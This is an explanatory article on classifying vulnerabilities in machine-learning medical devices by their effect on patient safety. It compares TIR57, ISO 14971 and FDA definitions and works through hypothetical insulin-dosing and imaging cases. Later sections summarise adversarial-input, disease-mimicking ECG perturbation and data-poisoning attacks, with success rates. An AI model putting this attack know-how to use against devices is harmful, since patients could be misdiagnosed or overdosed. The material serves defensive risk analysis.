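# Classifying security vulnerabilities of machine-learning medical devices by their effect on patient safety

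## Machine-learning medical devices and the vocabulary of risk

A machine-learning medical device is a regulated medical device whose function depends on a model trained on data. Most analyze medical images, others monitor heart rhythms, and a few advise patients on drug doses. Like all software, these devices contain vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The possible effects on patients range from exposed medical records to death from a wrong treatment. Manufacturers and regulators classify vulnerabilities by these effects, and the classification largely determines what a manufacturer must do about each one.

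Classifying security vulnerabilities by their effect on patient safety draws on two professions that developed separately. Security engineers describe what an attacker can do to data and functions, while device-safety engineers describe how people get hurt. Each profession has its own terms, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion.

### When software is a medical device

A product's intended use determines whether it is a medical device. Arandia, Garate and Mabe (2022), in *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices*, compare the European and American definitions. The European regulation explicitly covers software, along with instruments, implants and reagents, if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. The American definition, as they quote it, does not list software but includes any "similar or related article" with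 a comparable purpose. Both exclude products that work mainly by chemical or pharmacological action, which are drugs. Their example is a smartwatch that measures the pulse. The watch is a medical device if someone will use the readings to diagnose or treat a disease, but not if the wearer only wants to know her pulse after a workout. A flaw in the sensor's code would therefore be a medical-device vulnerability in the first case and an ordinary bug in the second.

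Regulators also distinguish software that is itself the device from software inside a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* uses the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's definition, under which software as a medical device serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. Software *in* a medical device is integral to the hardware. The FDA has a third category for software that manufacturers use to make or maintain devices. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each of the first two. d-Nav, which predicts insulin doses for people with diabetes, is standalone software that a patient can install on a mobile phone. GI Genius, which looks for lesions during an endoscopy, comes bundled with hardware from the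 same company. Standalone software is now more common among new authorisations, making up 63 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy Innolitics.

The distinction matters to anyone tracing a flaw, because a company that sells only an app does not choose the phone, its operating system or whatever else the owner has installed, whereas a company that also sells the hardware controls at least that. The boundary of the device can also be hard to see from outside. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from the research organisation MITRE, lists several roles a model may have. It may be the device itself, a component on which the device's essential performance depends, such as one that calculates the dose in an insulin pump, or a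 tool that only supports clinical work around the device, for example by drafting visit reports.

### How many there are, and in which specialties

Counts usually come from FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a public list of products authorised for sale in the United States. The update of 4 September 2026 brought it to 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,230 entries in radiology, or 76%. The rest are in cardiovascular devices (154), neurology (76), anaesthesiology (30), gastroenterology and urology (27), haematology (22) and other categories (75). Chase and colleagues reported 1,357 entries at 30 September 2025, of which 1,039 were in radiology, so the total grew by nearly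 a fifth in about a year while radiology's share hardly changed.

The FDA compiles the list behind these figures by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, as IntuitionLabs explains, and warns that the result is not comprehensive. The specialties are the FDA's own review panels, which, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) notes, do not correspond exactly to the settings where people use the devices. The 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, accounts for 1,553 of the 1,614. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes this as the route for moderate-risk devices, but "moderate" describes the product as a whole and does not rank the flaws in it.

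The number of devices in a specialty is a poor guide to where patients get hurt. Mitra and colleagues found relatively more adverse-event reports for devices in clinical chemistry (the panel that covers blood-glucose management), cardiology and neurology than radiology's dominance of the list would suggest. Clinical chemistry had only 6 of the 691 devices in October 2023, according to one count that IntuitionLabs cites. A plausible reason is that a radiologist normally looks at the scan as well as the software's output, while many glucose managers and heart monitors run on a patient's phone with no clinician watching.

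Mesko reports that no authorised device uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, while the Congressional Research Service says only that none appears to. Nearly all these devices take a fairly narrow input, such as an image or a series of measurements, and return a classification or a number.

### Training, inference, and models that change

A developer trains a machine-learning model by supplying examples, rather than writing the rules as a programmer does in conventional software. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the outputs fit the examples well. For a model that suggests insulin doses, the examples might be past glucose readings and doses together with the glucose levels that followed. The developer then tests the trained model on separate data that was not used in training.

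Inference is the use of a model on new inputs. The software runs each input through the model's weights to produce a prediction, without changing the model.

Chase and colleagues observe that interference with training damages every system the manufacturer deploys. By contrast, a false measurement at inference affects the model's output for one patient at one moment. In either case, the cause may be hard to find afterwards. An engineer can rerun ordinary code and step through it line by line, but a large model's weights provide no comparable trace of why it produced a particular output.

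An adaptive model keeps learning from new data after release, so it can adjust to its users quickly. Chase and colleagues warn that its updates may bypass the checks against a fixed test set that would have exposed an attack, and that the stream of new data gives an attacker a continuing opportunity to attack. A locked model learns only during development. The manufacturer can number its versions, test each one against the same data and know which is running in the field, but improving the model is slower and takes more labour.

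The FDA allows a middle course called a predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, and it then does not need to return to the regulator for each one. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. A model with locked weights can still vary in performance because hospitals and patients vary. For roughly this reason, the FDA has contracted ECRI (2026), a non-profit that evaluates medical equipment, to track how AI devices perform in real hospitals.

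### An insulin-dose adviser

A hypothetical device recommends insulin doses for people with diabetes. A glucose meter measures a drop of blood and sends the reading to an app on the patient's phone. The app sends it, with the recent history of readings and doses, to a model on a cloud server, which returns a recommended dose. In one version of the product, the app displays the dose and the patient injects the insulin. In the other, the app sends the dose to a pump, which delivers it. The model is locked, but every so often the manufacturer retrains it on data from its users and releases a new version.

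The manufacturer makes only the app and the model. Other companies make the meter, the phone and the pump. The meter and the pump are peripheral devices, meaning equipment that supplies the model's input or acts on its output.

This is close to products on the market. According to Mitra and colleagues, d-Nav accepts readings typed in by the patient or sent through the cloud from a linked meter or continuous sensor, and some of its components run on the phone while others may run on a server. The pump version is further from current practice. Automated insulin-delivery systems already connect sensors, algorithms and pumps, sometimes from several manufacturers, but Mitra and colleagues noted in 2025 that the algorithms were not yet machine-learning models, although they expected that to change.

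Insulin is a good test case because both too much and too little are dangerous. It lowers blood glucose, so an overdose can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and death, sometimes within hours. Too little leaves glucose high, which causes harm more slowly but can also kill.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify attacks by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that data and functions stay correct and complete, and that nobody changes them without authority. Availability means that users can access the data and functions when they need them.

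A stranger who copies a patient's glucose history from the insulin adviser's server breaches confidentiality. One who changes a reading on its way to the phone, or alters the model's weights, breaches integrity. If the server goes down and the app returns no dose, availability is lost. This is sometimes only an inconvenience, but Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities.

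Security risk is the risk that an attack compromises any of these properties, whether or not it harms a patient.

### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers start from the injury. Their main reference is ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. (Patient harm is narrower and covers injury to a patient's health, including death, but not the loss of private data alone.) A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. A *sequence of events* leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation. Without such a sequence, a hazard injures nobody; insulin in a closed vial is an example.

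A failure without an attacker shows how the chain works. A patient peels an orange and then measures her glucose without washing her hands. Her true level is 110 milligrams per decilitre, close to normal, but sugar on her fingertip mixes with the blood and the meter reports 260. The phone passes this reading to the model unchanged. Suppose the model calculates doses for a target of 110, with one unit of insulin lowering her glucose by about 50. It then recommends three units. Every component after the meter has worked as designed, but the recommended dose is enough to lower her glucose by about 150 when it is only 110.

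Here the hazard is excess insulin, and the sequence of events runs from the unwashed hand to the injection. The hazardous situation begins when she has insulin in her body that she does not need. The possible harm is severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. She may avoid it by eating something when she feels shaky, or by distrusting the reading and measuring again before injecting. In the pump version, nobody has to look at the reading before the insulin goes in, so a second measurement is much less likely.

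Problems with input data are common in practice. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse-event reports on machine-learning devices in which over 80% of the events concerned data acquisition, meaning that the device captured wrong data or none. Such reports include only events that somebody noticed and filed, so the true share could well be different. Still, it would be odd to analyse only the model in one of these devices.

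ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The chain gives a way to estimate the probability, by splitting it in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P₂ the probability that it then leads to harm. With invented figures: if one dose in 10,000 follows a badly contaminated reading, and one such dose in 20 causes severe hypoglycaemia, then the probability of harm is 1 in 200,000 per dose. That sounds remote. But 10,000 patients taking four doses a day use 40,000 doses, and would suffer such an episode about every five days. A manufacturer could reduce P₁ by having the app ask for a second measurement after a sudden jump, and P₂ by having it warn the patient to watch for symptoms. Neither step changes the severity.

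An attacker could cause the same error as the orange by changing 110 to 260 somewhere between the meter and the phone. The same three units would follow, with the same consequences. A vulnerability that allows this is safety-relevant, meaning that its exploitation could plausibly lead to patient harm. A vulnerability that only lets someone read the glucose history seems to belong in a different class, along with flaws that only reduce the device's effectiveness, its ability to produce the intended clinical result. Many real flaws are harder to classify, which leaves open which flaws in such a system can injure the patient, who decides, and by what method.

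## The line between security risk and patient safety risk

*Principles for medical device security* (TIR57, 2016) is the main American reference for telling safety-relevant vulnerabilities from those that only expose data or degrade a device. This technical information report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical equipment, explains how a manufacturer can manage security risk alongside the safety process of ISO 14971.

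### Two overlapping sets

A diagram in TIR57 shows security risks and safety risks as partly overlapping sets. Jung and Son (2026) include an adapted version in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. In that version, a security risk may affect confidentiality, integrity, availability or the effectiveness of the system, but it belongs to the overlap only if it results in patient harm.

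With the insulin adviser, copying the glucose history is purely a security risk. Changing a reading from 110 to 260 is both a security risk and a safety risk, because it can cause an overdose. Sugar on an unwashed finger can also cause an overdose by raising the reading, but this is purely a safety risk because no attacker is involved.

A manufacturer usually has to classify vulnerabilities rather than the individual risks shown in the diagram, and one vulnerability can carry several risks. Suppose the administrator's password on the cloud server is easy to guess. An intruder could copy the histories, shut the server down or replace the model. Copying the histories is outside the overlap, but replacing the model is well inside it, so the weak password is safety-relevant whatever else it allows. Because many vulnerabilities share an attack route and an impact, *Software as a Medical Device*,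 a handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), suggests grouping them to keep the work manageable. A manufacturer could group all those that give full control without a login, for example, and judge the effect on safety, confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the whole group.

### Safety, effectiveness and security

TIR57 took its view of what needs protecting from IEC 80001-1, a 2010 international standard on hospital networks that include medical devices. The standard's three key properties are safety, effectiveness, and data and systems security. Jung and Son point out that it spreads responsibility over hospitals as well as manufacturers, which probably explains why the list is so wide. A hospital that runs a network has to worry about injuries, but also about whether clinicians can do their work and whether records stay private.

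IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021 as part of the newer 81001 series, also has "safety, effectiveness and security" in its title. It covers security activities over a product's life cycle. According to RAPS, Japan requires the standard, while the United States and Europe recommend it. Filippini and Simensen (2025), in *Safety and security co-design with application to medical device industry*, place both standards in a hierarchy under the European device regulation. Most of the security requirements are in the lower layers, and manufacturers verify them to satisfy the safety requirements at the top. On this view, manufacturers secure a device largely for the sake of safety, and it is unclear where a breach that injures nobody would fit.

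### Competing definitions of harm

TIR57 extends the ISO 14971 definition of harm by adding "or reduction in effectiveness, or breach of data and systems security", as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. The two new items correspond to the second and third key properties. Under TIR57, a thief who copies a hospital's scans has caused harm even if no patient is worse off.

By contrast, FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) repeats the ISO definition of harm, as worded in the 2007 edition, but narrows it to patient harm. This term covers only patients and expressly excludes the loss of confidential information. It also omits damage to property and the environment and, read literally, injury to a nurse. The FDA still recommends that manufacturers protect confidential data and notes that privacy law may require them to.

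| Definition | Injury to people | Damage to property or environment | Reduced effectiveness by itself | Data breach by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harm" in ISO 14971 | Yes | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| "Harm" in TIR57 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Patient harm" in the FDA's 2016 guidance | Patients only | No | No | Expressly excluded |

European guidance, as Jung and Son describe it, instead treats a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as a potential source of harm. This makes a breach a hazard in ISO vocabulary, whereas under TIR57 it is a harm in itself. Two manufacturers could therefore record the same database theft differently, even if they agreed on all the facts.

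### Two processes and what passes between them

The Johner Institute, which goes through TIR57 clause by clause, notes that the report deliberately copies the chapter structure of ISO 14971. Each step of the safety process has a counterpart on the security side, and a manufacturer can run the two in parallel. For the insulin adviser, the steps would look roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a plan and decides in advance which risks it will accept. The security plan adds tests such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.
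2. Both teams start from the intended use. The security team also maps the surroundings, including the meter, the phone, the pump and the cloud server.
3. The safety team lists hazards, such as excess insulin, and the sequences of events that lead from each one to a hazardous situation. The security team lists assets (anything worth protecting, such as the readings and the model's weights), threats, vulnerabilities and the adverse impacts that could follow.
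4. The safety team estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The security team makes an estimate for each combination of threat and vulnerability, and often judges exploitability because an attacker has no failure rate.
5. Each team compares its estimates with the criteria, adds controls, confirms that they work and judges the risk that remains.
6. After release, the safety team follows complaints and injuries. The security team reads logs and watches for malware and for warnings from suppliers and researchers.

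The security team hands over every risk that could injure someone to the safety team. For example, the safety file would list an intruder altering glucose readings in transit as a cause of excess insulin, alongside testing blood from an unwashed finger. The safety team can then judge how badly a patient could be harmed, which security engineers are seldom qualified to do. According to RAPS, the manufacturer must update the safety assessment if a newly discovered vulnerability adds to an attack route, affects a use that nobody had considered or introduces a risk that the assessment did not cover.

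Each team also needs to check the controls the other adds. A password on the pump keeps strangers out, but it could delay a paramedic who needs to stop the insulin, so the safety team has to review it. The Johner Institute gives a similar example and reports that TIR57 ranks security below safety in emergencies. The safety team might add a command that lets a clinician stop the pump remotely. That command gives attackers another way into the pump, so the security team has to review it. FDA's guidance on applications to market a device, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), includes this cross-check among the aims of security risk management.

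A risk's place in the diagram also affects how the manufacturer may decide what to do about it. The Johner Institute explains that TIR57 allows a decision based on costs and benefits if a security risk cannot harm patients. A company might reasonably decline to spend a large sum on fixing a flaw that exposes only serial numbers. The same reasoning would be hard to defend for a flaw that could harm patients but had been wrongly placed outside the overlap.

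Sources differ on whether security needs a risk management process separate from safety. RAPS quotes an annex to ISO 14971 that mentions data and systems security to avoid "any misunderstanding that a separate process would be needed". The FDA calls security risk management "distinct" from the safety process, since the possible harms and the factors to assess may differ. The two positions overlap, because the ISO annex allows special methods for security and the FDA accepts a security process built into a manufacturer's existing ones. But the FDA clearly rejects inferring one risk from the other. It notes that a device with a large software risk may have a small cybersecurity risk because of its design, and vice versa. A simple unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but it would need many more if it were used in a safety-critical control loop.

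### From guidance to requirements

TIR57 is only guidance, although the Johner Institute points out that the FDA recognises it and that European law expects manufacturers to follow the state of the art. AAMI went further with ANSI/AAMI SW96, *Standard for medical device security* (2023), which sets requirements for security risk management within the ISO 14971 process. AAMI intends manufacturers to use it with TIR57 and TIR97, a companion report on devices already on the market. TechNation (2023), a trade magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, calls SW96 the first consensus standard with specific security requirements for a product's entire life cycle.

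SW96 left the sorting of risks much the same and mainly changed what a manufacturer has to do and document. A summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, mentions periodic reviews to confirm that the manufacturer has considered all security risks and completed its controls. The manufacturer also has to find vulnerabilities and develop, test and deploy patches. Managers who know the device must review the whole process at planned intervals and record their decisions. An auditor can check compliance with these requirements more easily than with advice. But the standard is voluntary, and the FDA guidance that refers to it for the interface between the two processes is non-binding.

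Neither document settles how to treat a trained model. In *Towards the Development of a Data Security Risk Management Framework*, Jayaneththi, Mc Caffery and Regan compared nine risk-management standards and frameworks, including ISO 14971, TIR57 and AAMI 34971, which applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. None gave guidelines for managing data-security risk in medical AI models. TIR57 did better than most because it listed threats, vulnerabilities and some controls, but it lacked a structured method for calculating risk. AAMI 34971 covered only safety-related risks. The researchers were arguing for their own framework and did not include SW96, so the comparison is best read as a list of gaps in the older documents.

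### Three imaging cases

Radiology's dominance among authorised AI devices makes imaging a good place to test the line. The three attacks below are hypothetical.

In the first case, an intruder copies 50,000 chest scans, with names attached, from a hospital's archive. The original scans are unchanged, and the model that reads them gives the same answers as before. This breach of confidentiality is a harm under TIR57, but not a patient harm under the FDA's definition. Under ISO 14971 it would count only if someone argued that the data were property. A data-only label therefore looks right, but the breach could still lead to patient harm in two ways. Stolen data can help an attacker prepare an attack on the model. Jayaneththi and colleagues also list medical identity theft among the consequences of a breach, and if an impostor obtains treatment under a patient's name, the impostor's test results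 may end up in the patient's record. The copying itself injures nobody, but a manufacturer should consider both possibilities before it writes "no patient harm".

The second attack disables a triage tool that examines brain scans as they arrive and alerts a specialist when it finds signs of a stroke that needs urgent treatment. An attacker takes the tool's server offline for an evening. The vulnerability is safety-relevant, even though no data leak and the tool produces no wrong output, because brain tissue dies while a stroke patient waits. The FDA's 2026 guidance explicitly includes delayed or denied care from an unavailable system among the concerns of safety risk management.

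The risk depends on what the hospital does without the tool. If radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival, with urgent cases announced by telephone, the delay may be a few minutes. If the hospital has reduced its night staff because the tool was working well, the delay could be much longer. Evidence from real outages is suggestive but thin. RAPS describes a 2020 case in Düsseldorf in which a cyberattack closed an emergency department, and a woman who had to go to a more distant hospital died shortly after reaching it. Prosecutors investigated for two months and could not establish legal causation. In Britain, the National Health Service has confirmed that a long delay in blood-test results after a ransomware attack contributed to a patient's death. There is no evidence that the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 raised mortality in the service. All three attacks disrupted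 much more than a single AI tool.

In the third case, an attacker lowers a cancer detector's sensitivity, the share of actual cancers that it flags. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people a year, of whom 60 have cancer, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The detector now flags 48 of the cancers instead of 54. The clinic would have trouble noticing, because the detector still runs at its usual speed and most of its answers are correct. The yearly number of flagged cancers would also vary by about seven from chance alone, and the people with missed cancers believe that they are healthy.

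This flaw affects patient safety and does not belong in the data-or-effectiveness-only class, even though its direct effect is a reduction in effectiveness, which TIR57 calls a harm and ISO 14971 and the FDA do not. The detector's clinical result is a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis changes treatment. Six more people a year have tumours that keep growing until symptoms or a later scan reveal them. A device like this never touches a patient, so almost the only way it can injure anyone is by performing its function badly, which makes its effectiveness and safety nearly the same property.

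The FDA's 2016 guidance can accommodate this through the term *essential performance*, which it takes from the safety standard for electrical medical equipment. Essential performance is the performance of a clinical function, apart from basic safety, whose loss or degradation beyond the manufacturer's limits creates an unacceptable risk. If the manufacturer of the detector has set a limit of 85%, a fall to 80% crosses it. But the manufacturer chooses the limit, and with a limit of 75%, or none, the same attack could be mistaken for an ordinary decline in performance.

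Some losses of effectiveness are harmless. If an attack slows the detector from 10 seconds per scan to 40, and nobody reads routine screening results until the next day, the product is worse but no patient is hurt. A long enough delay in the stroke tool would matter a great deal. Somebody therefore has to work out what clinicians do with the output, because the affected property alone does not decide the class.

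### The filtering objection

Jung and Son doubt that manufacturers will do this reliably. They compared ten regulatory and guidance documents from Korea, the United States and the European Union, and concluded that all three jurisdictions base their security reviews on ISO 14971. They argue that a process built to find injuries filters out threats with no shown link to injury. A team may clearly identify a threat but give it low priority because it sees no way the threat could harm a patient. Threats to AI that mainly affect information security or system integrity may then be noticed only after the device is on the market, if at all. Their examples from ordinary security include ransomware on a hospital's image archive and large-scale data theft.

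The argument is plausible, and the stroke case shows how such filtering could happen. An engineer who looks for wrong outputs will find none if the server is switched off. But Jung and Son relied on documents. They acknowledge that they interviewed nobody and collected no figures on incidents or outcomes, so their evidence doesn't show how often the filtering happens.

One of Jung and Son's supporting cases arguably counts against their position. In June 2019 the FDA and Medtronic disclosed that someone nearby could use a wireless flaw in certain insulin pumps to change the settings or the delivery of insulin. They recommended replacing older pumps although they knew of no injured patient. Jung and Son take this as a sign that security risks matter before the usual safety end points are reached. But a risk under ISO 14971 does not require an injury to have occurred, and an ordinary safety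 analysis ought to catch a hazard as obvious as unauthorised insulin delivery. Their other case, URGENT/11, supports them better. This set of flaws in a widely used communication component affected hospital networks as well as individual devices, so a manufacturer that examined only its own product could easily underestimate the risk.

The objection also applies less to American guidance than to European guidance. The FDA already treats security risk management as distinct from safety risk management and counts delayed care as a safety issue. A manufacturer that followed the 2026 guidance closely would not filter out ransomware on an image archive if clinicians needed the images urgently.

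Jung and Son propose running separate safety and security processes within one quality management system. The safety process would follow ISO 14971, and the security process would be along the lines of ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard. The two would share design reviews, change control and monitoring after release. A single risk register would list threats to data and services even if they injure nobody, with links in both directions wherever a security event might affect safety. This is close to what TIR57 already describes. The main difference is that the manufacturer would permanently record and formally manage security-only risks, so that somebody could find them again when circumstances changed.

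Filippini and Simensen think that links between separate processes may not be enough. They analysed a generalised version of a real system, without any machine learning, in which a radiotherapist watches live video of a patient's eye during proton treatment and stops the beam if the eye moves. If the video lagged, the beam could irradiate healthy tissue. The developers had designed safety checks that used time stamps to detect old images. They assessed security later and separately, and added measures such as firewalls. The system passed both assessments, but the safety checks relied on its clocks, and neither assessment covered an attacker who tampered with them. Safety engineers usually don't consider two independent faults happening at once, but an attacker can cause several together. Filippini and Simensen therefore want engineers to design for safety and security jointly from the start.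 This is a single analysis on paper, with no demonstrated attack, but it identifies a kind of gap that a shared risk register would not close, because nobody had recorded the risk in either assessment.

### The case for keeping patient harm narrow

There are good reasons not to adopt TIR57's wide definition everywhere and call every breach a harm. Severity scales become hard to use if they have to rank a leaked address list against a missed tumour. Security teams find far more flaws than they can fix at once, and a label that applies to nearly all of them does not help teams decide what to fix first. Data theft also has its own laws and regulators, so it can be punished without being classed as patient harm.

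The FDA also narrowed its test to patient harm when it finalized the 2016 guidance. The draft had manufacturers assess the risk to a device's "essential clinical performance", which the final version replaced with safety and essential performance, according to FDA slides on the changes. The new test, as the National Law Review observes, corresponds more closely to the existing rules on when a manufacturer must report a correction, so lawyers and engineers can ask the same question about a flaw.

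A narrow definition also protects patients when security and safety conflict. If a data breach and an overdose both count as "harms", a manufacturer could justify a slow login on an insulin pump by citing the records it protects. Separate terms make the tradeoff visible, so a reviewer can object to it.

On balance, the narrow definition seems better for naming outcomes, provided that manufacturers do not also use it to decide which flaws to examine. They need to ask whether each flaw could injure a patient, even if it first seems to affect only data, availability or effectiveness. The answer can also change while the code stays the same. A small loss of sensitivity in the cancer detector may do little harm while two radiologists read every scan, but much more once the clinic uses only one. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends that manufacturers assess the future impact of vulnerabilities that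 pose no apparent risk to patients.

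## What each kind of attack on a model does

When a security team finds a vulnerability in a machine-learning medical device, it usually asks first what kind of attack the flaw would allow, which suggests a provisional class. *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations, sorts attacks by the security property they violate and the part of healthcare they affect. It puts data poisoning and attacks on the inputs of a finished model under integrity, availability and patient safety, and attacks that extract information from a model under confidentiality and privacy alone. This is a sensible first guess, but the same attack can be harmless or deadly depending on the device.

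What an attack can do also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. In every case, the attacker needs a way into the device, often through connected equipment such as a glucose meter.

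### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has crafted to make a model produce a wrong output. The attacker doesn't change the device, but needs a way to alter the input and, usually, some knowledge of the model.

Concern about such attacks in medicine dates to a 2019 *Science* article by Finlayson and colleagues. Researchers have since demonstrated them on heart tracings, brain recordings and CT images. They have also found that visible alterations can work, and that a line of text can mislead some newer models.

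The standard formula is the same in every field. *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*, which concerns battery management, writes it in essentially this form:

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the original input, such as a scan stored as a list of pixel values.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change, with one number for each pixel, so x + δ is the altered scan.
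- f is the model, and f(x + δ) is its output for the altered scan.
- y is the correct answer, such as "cancer".
- L is the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. Training makes the loss small, and the attacker tries to make it large.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel.
- ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size.
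- "max" means that the attacker looks for the δ within the limit that gives the greatest loss.

An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for auditing software that detects epileptic seizures in brain recordings, includes attacks that push the model towards "seizure" and others that push it towards "no seizure". A missed seizure and a false alarm have very different consequences, so the manufacturer has to consider both kinds of attack.

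Small changes to medical images can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports attacks on classifiers for five public collections of medical images, including one for pneumonia. The attacks came from a standard suite that normally has full access to the model, and they could change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 steps of brightness (ε = 4/255). Models that relied on patterns a tiny change can destroy fell to 0% balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the possible diagnoses. This is worse than guessing because an attacker who knows the right diagnosis can alter each image to make the model give a different one.

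The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers include attacked examples in the training data. Models trained this way kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74% under the same attack. The pneumonia model, for example, scored 84% on clean images and 74% on attacked ones. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports a better result for a model that finds faint objects in CT images. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one type of white-box attack to 7% for classification, or 13% when the training also covered locating the objects. The model did its normal task as well as before. But the images showed a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient, and real anatomy varies much more.

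Other researchers try to detect altered images instead. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a check that disturbs each image when the model is used and compares the model's predictions. The check needs no retraining, so it would suit a device already on the market. The paper claims unusually high detection rates against white-box attacks and says that an attacker could not adapt to the check. Manufacturers should want independent confirmation of the second claim before relying on it.

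Adversarial inputs are provisionally classified as safety-relevant because a wrong output can lead to a wrong treatment. This classification could change if nobody acts on the output, or if an independent check would catch the error in time.

### Why a small bound does not mean a small clinical effect

The bound ε limits the change to the input but does not directly limit the change to the output, let alone what happens to the patient.

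A simplified cancer detector shows why. Suppose it takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and reports cancer if the total is above zero. Suppose a scan scores 0.5 and ε is 4/255, or about 0.016. No single pixel can then move the score by more than 0.000016. But if every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by about 0.79 and the detector reports no cancer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.0035. Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many small coordinated changes can add up in them too.

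The detector's output also has no small errors, because its report either includes the tumour or omits it. A score just below the threshold has the same effect as one far below it.

Measures of signal quality can miss changes that matter to a model. *ECGGuard* (2026) concerns watermarks, which are hidden marks added to an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Models often rely on different features from those cardiologists look at, so a watermark can alter what the model uses while leaving the recording almost unchanged by the usual measures. This can happen without an attacker, since the person adding the watermark usually means no harm.

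Ordinary faults can also do as much damage as deliberate attacks. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested models on brain recordings from nine people and found that strong random sensor noise and lost channels reduced accuracy about as much as optimised attacks did. *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome* suggests that a model's sensitivity to small attacks may indicate how well it would cope with noise in general. If so, some of these vulnerabilities are reliability problems that belong in the safety file even if nobody attacks the device.

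The insulin adviser is different because it has only a few inputs. Raising one glucose reading by 5 milligrams per decilitre would add about a tenth of a unit to the dose, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. To cause an overdose, the attacker has to make a large but believable change. *ROAST* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who alters glucose readings or heart rates but keeps them within the range possible for a living patient. Testing a device like this only against tiny changes would miss the main danger.

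### Alterations that look like disease

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) apply similar reasoning to ECGs. They argue that a cardiologist would dismiss the jagged traces of a conventional attack as interference, so they looked for a smooth waveform that resembles a real heart problem and would fool a model when added to almost any patient's recording. In the formula, the attacker now uses one shared δ to maximise the average loss over many patients, and the limit on δ becomes a set of rules about what a heart can plausibly produce. The waveform could reach 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the electrode, at least ten times the 10 microvolts typical of "invisible" attacks.

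Jia and Liao developed the waveform on a public ECG dataset, using one model to which they had full access. The attack succeeded on that model 82% of the time. It succeeded 58% and 31% of the time on models of two other designs, and 29% and 35% of the time on two other datasets. An attacker who knows nothing about the target would therefore succeed much less often than one who has the model, but still fairly often.

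About 90% of the successful attacks made the model classify the tracing as a heart attack, although the researchers had not targeted a particular diagnosis. The safety team can therefore name a specific hazardous situation, in which a healthy person receives emergency treatment for a heart attack. How often this would happen depends on the clinicians who read the tracing. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found the alterations plausible, but this part of their case is weak because they give no numbers.

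In the same study, a model trained against conventional noise attacks also resisted the forged waveform about 90% of the time, but a model trained only against the forged waveform resisted conventional attacks just 3% of the time. A manufacturer that has tested its device against one kind of adversarial input therefore can't assume that the device would withstand another.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model. The attacker needs access to the training data or one of its sources. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) points out that the attacker does not need access to the deployed device. Every copy of a model trained on the corrupted data has the resulting fault, as with any interference with training. Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022), in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*,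 regard poisoning as the greatest threat to machine-learning systems.

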